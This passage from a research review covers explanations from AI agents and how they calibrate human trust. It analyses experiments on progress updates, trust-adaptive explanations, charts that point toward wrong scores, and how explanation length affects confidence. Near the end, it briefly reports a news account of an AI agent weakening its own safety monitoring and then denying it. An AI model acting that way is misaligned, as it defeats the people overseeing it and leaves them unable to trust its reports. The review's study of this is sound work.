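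Because the two versions contained much the same information, this study tests timing more cleanly than most. Updates raised trust by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.01 to 0.60), a small effect that was only just significant. They raised ratings of the assistant's speed by much more, 1.2 points, although it took exactly as long. They also made people less frustrated, both when people gave the assistant their full attention and when they had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

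The assistant followed a script and made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether updates help people catch one. Helping people catch mistakes may be the most useful thing updates do for warranted trust. For example, if the assistant has picked the wrong Mr Bergheim from the contacts, the driver can notice this from an update and stop it in time. Kirmayr and colleagues also didn't test a version that only said "working on it" every few seconds, so some of the benefit may have come from any sign of progress rather than from the content of the updates.

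In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted detail early and less later, once the assistant had proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less", one said. They wanted the detail back for requests that were new, ambiguous or risky, such as sending an email. This is close to Papagni and colleagues' schedule. But nobody in the study received less detail over time. Participants had used the assistant for less than an hour and were imagining how they would feel after months.

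People aren't always good at predicting how much detail they will want. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) describes an experiment in which 74 people expected a system to be more accurate if it highlighted individual words than if it explained only its overall judgement of a document. After using both versions, half preferred the less detailed one, and trust in the two didn't differ. Thirteen people found the highlighting distracting. Users of an in-car assistant might likewise tire of updates sooner than they expect.

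How much detail helps also depends on what else people are doing. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), participants shared control of a robot through a joystick. They preferred a detailed display when shelving objects, but a sparse one when sorting objects in a cluttered and ambiguous scene, where the sparse display also raised their trust. Kirmayr's interviewees, by contrast, wanted more detail in ambiguous cases. This may be because the interviewees were thinking of a request the assistant could misunderstand, whereas the joystick users had to keep steering while they took in the feedback.

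Hamid and colleagues report that the passengers in the virtual-reality car from the previous section wanted to hear at once about an emergency vehicle. One explained that the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too." Another wanted fewer messages about things they were already watching. An agent that explains at fixed intervals can't adapt to either preference. Fixed intervals are easy to program and suit experiments, but there is no obvious reason a person would need an explanation every five seconds or every tenth trip.

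### Supporting low trust and questioning high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that instead changes what it shows according to how much the person trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an initial answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the assistant to help them. This rating determined what the assistant showed with the next problem.

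Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for a patient's symptoms. The assistant was simulated and usually well calibrated, meaning it was right about as often as its stated confidence implied, which was 71% of the time overall. A second version for laypeople was overconfident and right 64% of the time. On their own, laypeople got 67% right and doctors 74%, so the doctors had some reason to be sceptical.

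The first experiment included no explanations and tested whether trust affects the next decision. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the assistant's, because doctors almost never changed their minds when the assistant agreed with them.

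Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and switching to the assistant's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions at each trust level and correlated the averages, which hides most of the variation between people and between problems. For example, a doctor who gives a trust rating of 3 may still accept the next diagnosis. The high correlations therefore don't necessarily contradict the much weaker links between trust and reliance reported in the first section.

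They then added explanations. If a person's last rating was 4 or lower, the assistant supported its next answer with three or four sentences written by GPT-4o, a language model. For a diagnosis of acute laryngitis, it might mention the patient's hoarseness and recent cold. The person could not decide until 15 seconds after the advice appeared. If the last rating was 9 or 10, the assistant gave a counter-explanation, which supported the answer but included one or two reasons it might be wrong. In the same case, it might add that pain in the right tonsil could suggest a different infection.

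The table compares these adaptive explanations with no explanation, at the moments when trust was low or high. The ranges cover the three settings.

| Explanation | Main error | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, at low trust | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation, at high trust | Over-reliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

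Total inappropriate reliance is the share of right answers people rejected plus the share of wrong answers they accepted. It fell, so the supporting explanations didn't just make people more compliant. When the assistant used both kinds of explanation with the same person, accuracy over all disagreements was higher than with either kind alone.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of its right answers with adaptive explanations and 65% without. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers with adaptive explanations and 56% without. Llama's explanations were also more informative than GPT-4o's. Llama reasoned through each question ten times, and a counter-explanation came from one of the attempts that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, there was no counter-explanation,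 so seeing one was a sign that the model was unsure.

GPT-4o's supporting explanations had no such link to the assistant's accuracy, because it was told to make a convincing case for whichever answer the assistant had given, right or wrong. The explanations may still have helped, either because a right answer is easier to argue for or because people had to stop and think. Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses separately. A ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so counter-explanations may work partly by slowing people down. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking didn't help. But the message came before the advice appeared, when people had nothing new to think about, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from the 15-second wait.

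### Why constant explanations did worse

Other participants saw a supporting explanation with every problem. This helped less than the adaptive policy, and doctors' final decisions were less accurate than with no explanation. Among laypeople with the well-calibrated assistant, it increased under-reliance when trust was low. Constant counter-explanations also helped less than adaptive ones, and with the overconfident assistant they did harm when trust was high.

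At moments of low trust, people under the constant and adaptive policies saw the same kind of explanation, so the difference must come from what had happened earlier or from which people had low trust at that point. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time had met too many convincing arguments for wrong answers and stopped believing the explanations. Constant explanations may also have already persuaded everyone who was easy to persuade. The people whose trust was still low would then be the most stubborn, and a new explanation would do little for them.

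The evidence against constant explanation is also weaker than the evidence for adaptive explanation, because the significance tests compare the adaptive policy only with no explanation. Each group had 20 or 30 people, so a few persistent sceptics could account for many of the low-trust moments. The tests allow for this. An analysis that weighted each person equally gave similar but imprecise results, with fewer than ten people in most of the low-trust and high-trust comparisons.

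Part of the adaptive policy's advantage over constant explanation could come from explaining less often. A comparison group that received as many explanations as the adaptive group, but at random moments, would have shown more clearly whether low trust is the right cue for explaining.

### A robot that adapts its behaviour instead

The supervised robot described earlier also adapted to trust, but through its choice of route. It took the route its supervisor expected only when her trust was low. Trust rose significantly over the ten rounds. It also rose when the robot always took the expected route, and the two increases didn't differ significantly (p = 0.149).

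Zahedi and colleagues take this to mean that the adaptive policy builds trust about as well at a much lower cost. But they acknowledge that trust rose more slowly under their policy, and the comparison involved few people. Judging by the reported statistics, only 18 of the 24 people in the adaptive group and 10 of the 18 in the other group remained after the researchers excluded those who rarely watched the robot. In their model, people watch the robot less when they trust it more, so the exclusion may have removed some of the people who trusted the predictable robot most.

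The average total cost was 156 under the adaptive policy and 3,170 when the robot always did what people expected. Most of this gap comes from one of the four tasks, in which the expected route had a cost of 500 and the best route 19. In the other three, the expected route's cost was only 2 to 9 higher. The robot received the high-cost task whenever trust was at its highest level, so a robot that always took the expected route incurred the cost of 500 repeatedly. The saving would be much smaller if the cost difference in that task were more typical.

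This robot varied its behaviour and gave no explanations. Zahedi and colleagues leave open whether a route that makes sense only after an explanation would build as much trust as one the supervisor already expected.

### Guessing trust or asking for it

The robot got its measure of trust from four questions its supervisor answered after every round. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant got a rating after every problem. Few people would give a navigation app this feedback every morning, so an agent in daily use would have to infer trust from users' behavior.

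In *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, Vogel (2022) used another search-and-rescue game to test an agent that adjusted its explanations to its estimate of the player's trust. The agent lowered the estimate when the player ignored a suggestion and raised it by a smaller amount when the player followed one. Suggestions that the agent was unsure about changed the estimate less. When the estimate was low, the agent added its confidence, the main factors behind the suggestion and a counterexample, and it dropped these one at a time as the estimate rose. Eleven people played with this agent and 15 with one that chose its explanations at random.

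The estimate correlated only weakly with the trust people reported afterwards (r = 0.19, p = 0.34), and the adaptive agent did not significantly improve trust or the score. With 26 people, the true correlation could still be moderate. But the weak correlation fits the scouting-robot experiments, where rejecting a recommendation wasn't always a sign of distrust.

A later paper from the same group, *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), was more favourable. It found, with 60 participants, that explanations adapted to estimated trust raised reported trust more than random ones did (p = 0.041). The study may extend the thesis experiment, since Vogel is a co-author and each group has 15 people, the number the thesis had aimed for. If so, adding as few as four participants changed the result from no effect to a significant one, and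 neither result is very secure.

An agent that adapted its explanations to the player's workload also raised trust, so the benefit may not depend on estimating trust. A third agent explained more when it predicted that the team would score badly. Its teams averaged 19 points, compared with 25 for teams whose agent explained at random. Verhagen and colleagues think the struggling players lost time because they had the most to read.

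Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the course of the interaction. One of them keeps a running score τ between −1 and 1 and updates it after each problem:

new τ = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old τ

The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest problem counts. With r = 0.3, two right answers raise τ from 0 to 0.51, and a wrong answer then lowers it to 0.06. The other methods used the assistant's accuracy over the last five problems, its accuracy compared with the person's, a running score weighted by its confidence, and a statistical model fitted to earlier sessions.

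On new sessions, the correlations between these estimates and reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. None of the methods was good at finding low-trust moments. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of low-trust moments found with the share of alarms that are correct, were at most 0.5. A method would score 0.5 if it missed half of the low-trust moments and half of its alarms were false. An assistant that relied on such a method would give many of its supporting explanations to people who already trusted it enough, and who might then accept bad advice. Low trust is hard to detect partly because a running score gives the same estimate for everyone who has seen the same record, whether they started out enthusiastic or suspicious.

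A supervisor's behavior adds a little information about her trust. Zahedi and colleagues estimated from their data that supervisors watched the robot in 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of rounds at the four levels of trust, from lowest to highest. If all four levels are equally likely at first and the supervisor watches the next round, the chance that her trust is at the lowest level rises only from 25% to 34%, because people at the middle levels watch nearly as often. If she doesn't watch, the chance that it is at the highest level rises from 25% to 41%. A robot could learn more from several rounds, but her trust may change in the meantime.

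The agent also influences the behaviour it is trying to interpret. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) describes a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." This could show understanding, confidence in the car or mere compliance. Similarly, if an agent gives an explanation because trust seems low and the person follows its next suggestion, the explanation may have restored her trust, or she may want to avoid another one.

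Asking people to rate their trust may do little harm. On the science questions, participants who rated their trust after every problem got 61.9% of the disputed answers right, compared with 60.2% for participants who never rated it, and both groups relied on the assistant to a similar extent. The ratings can also be less frequent, since the beta model predicted trust fairly well from a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. But in both experiments, people learned immediately whether the agent had been right, which makes trust easier to predict than it usually is in daily use.

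Some agents may be able to use disagreement as a simpler cue for when to explain. If people hardly ever change their minds when an assistant agrees with them, it could explain only when they disagree, which it can detect whenever it sees their answer first. It would then not need to estimate trust, but it would also explain to people who already trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test this policy. A navigation app could similarly explain its route when a driver keeps leaving it, though she might only be stopping for petrol.

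## Explanations that sustain trust the agent has not earned

An agent that explains itself whenever trust falls will sometimes do so when trust should fall. The explanation may then keep people following an agent they should doubt. An experiment showed long before most people had used an AI system that this can happen even when the explanation is true.

### Knowing why an aid might err

In 2003, Dzindolet's team published three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture, with help from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid reliable. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even if it was reliable.

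In the last study, the researchers told some students that the aid might err because it looked for human-like shapes, and the shading of a tree can resemble one. These students trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

When the aid was good, the explanation helped people, because without it they rejected useful advice after a few errors. But it gave them no way to tell a good aid from a bad one, because shadows can fool an aid that errs once in fifty slides as well as one that errs once in three. A stated error rate, like the 30% in one of the scouting robot's templates, would at least have let students compare it with the mistakes they saw.

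In the beta model, an excuse of this kind could work by reducing the weight of every later failure. If the explanation cuts that weight from 4 to 0.5, while each success still counts for 1, trust in an app that is right only 60% of the time would settle at 0.75 instead of 0.27. Trust would be too high with the explanation and too low without it, though the app's accuracy is the same in both cases.

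An explanation given before a task can excuse errors that haven't happened yet. The students heard the reason beforehand, so this wasn't trust repair in the usual sense, which comes after an error.

### A chart that agreed with the wrong score

Hunsicker and colleagues designed the charts in their hiring experiment to have the opposite effect. They expected people to compare a wrong chart with the applicant's CV, notice the mismatch and reject the score. This required an expectation violation, which they measured by asking people whether the algorithm had returned the value they expected.

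The last column below shows how having charts correlated with each measure when the scores were wrong.

| Measure | Accurate scores | Inaccurate scores | Correlation with having charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.36 | −.05 |
| Perceived competence (1–5) | 2.89 | 2.71 | −.04 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.53 | −.01 |
| Distance between the person's rating and the score (points out of 100) | 14.65 | 26.94 | −.17 |

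People with charts found the wrong scores about as unexpected as people without them did, and trusted the algorithm about as little. They still gave ratings closer to those scores. The difference was roughly five points, compared with less than one point for accurate scores. (These are estimates from the reported correlations, after correcting what looks like a misprint in the standard deviations.)

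This effect is small compared with that of accuracy. Partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size, is the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. It was about .03 for explanations and, judging by the reported F value, about .53 for accuracy. The article prints .03 for accuracy as well, which must be an error. It also reports p < .001 for both the effect of explanations and their interaction with accuracy, but the F values imply about .012 and .007, which are still significant.

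Charts that contradicted the CV still made the score more persuasive, perhaps because people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of a trustworthy system, as Hunsicker and colleagues suggest. PLANT's users may have done the same with the "More Information" button. The charts also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5), but did not help them spot its errors. People may also have treated the chart as a second opinion, but it wasn't one, because the researchers had shifted its bars in the same direction as the score.

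### What the expectation violations explain

The team also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. Accurate scores lowered expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. The product, 0.45, is essentially the whole effect of accuracy on trust (0.44). People moved their ratings 12.3 points further from wrong scores than from right ones, and by the same calculation, expectation violation accounts for 5.3 of those points.

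Hunsicker and colleagues attribute the remainder partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. But anchoring would pull people's ratings towards a wrong score and so shrink the distance. A simpler explanation is that anyone who rates an applicant from the CV alone will give a rating further from a wrong score than from a right one, whether or not the score surprises them.

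The article calls the effect on trust fully mediated, which implies a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports. People answered the questions about expectation and trust together, after giving their own rating. Someone who had already decided the algorithm was poor might well tick "not what I expected" for that reason.

The team also hadn't preregistered this model. In their original plan, accuracy affected trust through perceived competence, and explanations changed how strongly accuracy affected perceived competence. While writing the paper, they decided that expectation violation made more sense as the link between accuracy and trust, which they disclose in a footnote. The new model is reasonable, but because they chose it at that stage, it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. The finding that charts drew people towards wrong scores was also exploratory, although the preregistration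 had mentioned that explanations might convince people rather than inform them.

Randomising which block came first kept order from systematically favouring accurate or inaccurate scores. But order also matters for repeated use, because people who saw the inaccurate scores first could later regain trust, while those who saw them last could lose trust they had already built. The analysis averages over the two orders. Comparing them might have shown whether charts help people regain trust faster, or whether they make people slower to notice that an accurate system has become inaccurate.

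### Quick readers and long answers

Checking an explanation takes effort, and many people put in very little. Participants finished the whole hiring study, including six CVs and several questionnaires, in under 13 minutes on average. In the student-dropout task, people often spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation.

Spillner and colleagues found that final decisions made in under two seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because the quick decisions were on easier cases. So participants weren't simply careless. Overall, people got 65.5% of cases right on their own and 72.3% with the AI. The AI alone got 73%, so people's oversight added nothing to its accuracy.

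When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. A written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 (95% interval 2 to 22), and a bar chart by 4.9. Highlighting in the data table had no significant effect, even though all three formats gave the same kind of information.

| People shown written explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
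|---|---|---|
| No previous experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Previous experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The written explanations were highly persuasive to people new to AI but barely helped them tell good advice from bad. These subgroup figures are descriptive. The written explanations and bar charts also came in a second round, which used a trained model instead of the first round's simulated AI, so the difference between the rounds may not be due entirely to the formats.

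Language models can write explanations of any length, and length itself makes people more confident. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Their study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice academic questions or short trivia, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

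In the second of two experiments, which used explanations of three lengths, people were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest kind was a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

To test whether long explanations also helped people recognise errors, the team calculated the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. A hundred words of reasoning therefore made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

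Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the stated confidence regardless of how sure the model was. In the first experiment, with the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations left out information the models had about their likely errors.

Steyvers and colleagues also report that people overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The team picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People who expected the accuracy they were used to would have been too optimistic, even if that expectation was reasonable elsewhere. The choice of questions doesn't affect the comparison between long and short explanations.

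*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examined language models' written reasoning and summaries of it. When people found either helpful, they tended to believe the answer was correct, and they became worse at detecting wrong answers. People found the explanation unhelpful and trusted the answer less for 36% of questions with the full reasoning and 43.6% with a summary. Their lower trust was usually justified, since most of those answers were wrong.

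A bad explanation can be a useful warning. If a developer trained the model to write clearer and more persuasive explanations for every answer, including the wrong ones, users could lose that warning even as user ratings improved.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations sometimes improve people's judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with different kinds of AI support.

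| Support | Agreed with correct predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations did best on both counts, and people rated them most favourably. This is a counterexample to the idea that a persuasive explanation must hide errors. However, people still failed to recover from about half of the wrong predictions. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 20 people, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

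The contrast may arise because LSAT questions test reasoning from a given text, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question. Readers can't check explanations of Steyvers's academic questions this way if they don't know the relevant chemistry or law. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help people and AI perform better together than either does alone, because they don't help people verify the answer.

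Sources can provide that check. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while verifiable sources reduced over-reliance on wrong ones. People also took inconsistencies within an answer as a sign that it was unreliable. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which matters if a designer is relying on users to ask for anything missing.

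Images are sometimes easy to check too. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) cites work in which explanations helped people find errors in image classification and helped groups better calibrate their confidence that a mushroom was edible. The saliency maps in the baggage experiment worked similarly, because a screener could see that the highlighted object wasn't a knife.

People also need a reason to check. In the hiring experiment, having the CV on the same page as the chart was not enough. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that over-reliance falls when checking becomes more worthwhile, and that questions designed to make people reason about an answer help them notice flawed claims. The counter-explanations that Srinivasan and Thomason showed when trust was high may have worked partly for that reason.

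Other explanations help without much checking because they change when the agent is likely to be wrong. The scouting robot's confidence figures did this, and the language models' wording in Steyvers's second experiment did too, once the researchers kept only the cases in which "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched the model's internal confidence. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

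Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though. Most of them had no specialist knowledge, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps mainly if the person can look it up or ask someone who knows. The matching was also done by selecting from existing data, so nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording was consistently reliable.

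### What an explanation after an error can tell people

People seem to read explanations most carefully when something has surprised them, as Spillner's participants did when the AI disagreed with them. An explanation after an error is therefore a good opportunity to teach people about the agent's weaknesses, but it can just as easily persuade them to dismiss a justified doubt.

Whether it should restore trust depends on how the agent comes to give it. Suppose the navigation app tells our commuter that an out-of-date map caused the closed-bridge mistake and that the problem is fixed. By the usual rule for updating probabilities,

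odds that the fault is fixed, after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if it is fixed / chance of the message if it isn't)

If she starts with even odds, the results for three invented policies are:

| When the app reports a fix | Chance of the message if the fault is fixed | Chance of the message if it isn't | Chance that it is fixed, given the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every error | 100% | 100% | 50% |
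| After a quick test | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| After a thorough test | 90% | 5% | 95% |

Under the first policy, the message is not evidence, however sensible the cause sounds. The commuter can't see which policy the app follows, and the wording may be identical under all three. If the message raises her trust by the same amount each time, the extra trust is warranted only when the maker has done the testing. PLANT's promise of a fix was safe to believe because the researchers controlled what happened on the following days, but few real developers have that control.

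An agent may also be wrong about its own conduct or misreport it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent running on OpenAI's models weakened a safety monitoring system and then denied having done so.

Later performance is harder to fake than an explanation. Suppose the app fails on one trip in three if the fault remains and on one in twenty if it is fixed. Each good trip then multiplies the odds of a fix by 0.95/0.67, or about 1.4. Three good trips are about as strong evidence as the message sent after a quick test, and five raise the chance of a fix from 50% to 85% without any message. It is sensible for a commuter's trust to recover at that pace, and an explanation that restores it much faster should be backed by some evidence.

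This suggests splitting the message that follows an error into a warning and a reassurance. The app should give the warning immediately, because the commuter may have to cross another bridge tomorrow. It could tell her that its map of closures is out of date and that she should check the road signs near the river. It can leave the reassurance until someone has tested the repair. *Justified or Just Convincing?* draws a related distinction between explanations that help people predict what a model will do and justifications that help them judge a particular answer. After an error, the commuter needs an explanation so that she knows which routes to doubt. When the app next suggests a doubtful route, she needs a justification that she can check before she reaches the bridge.
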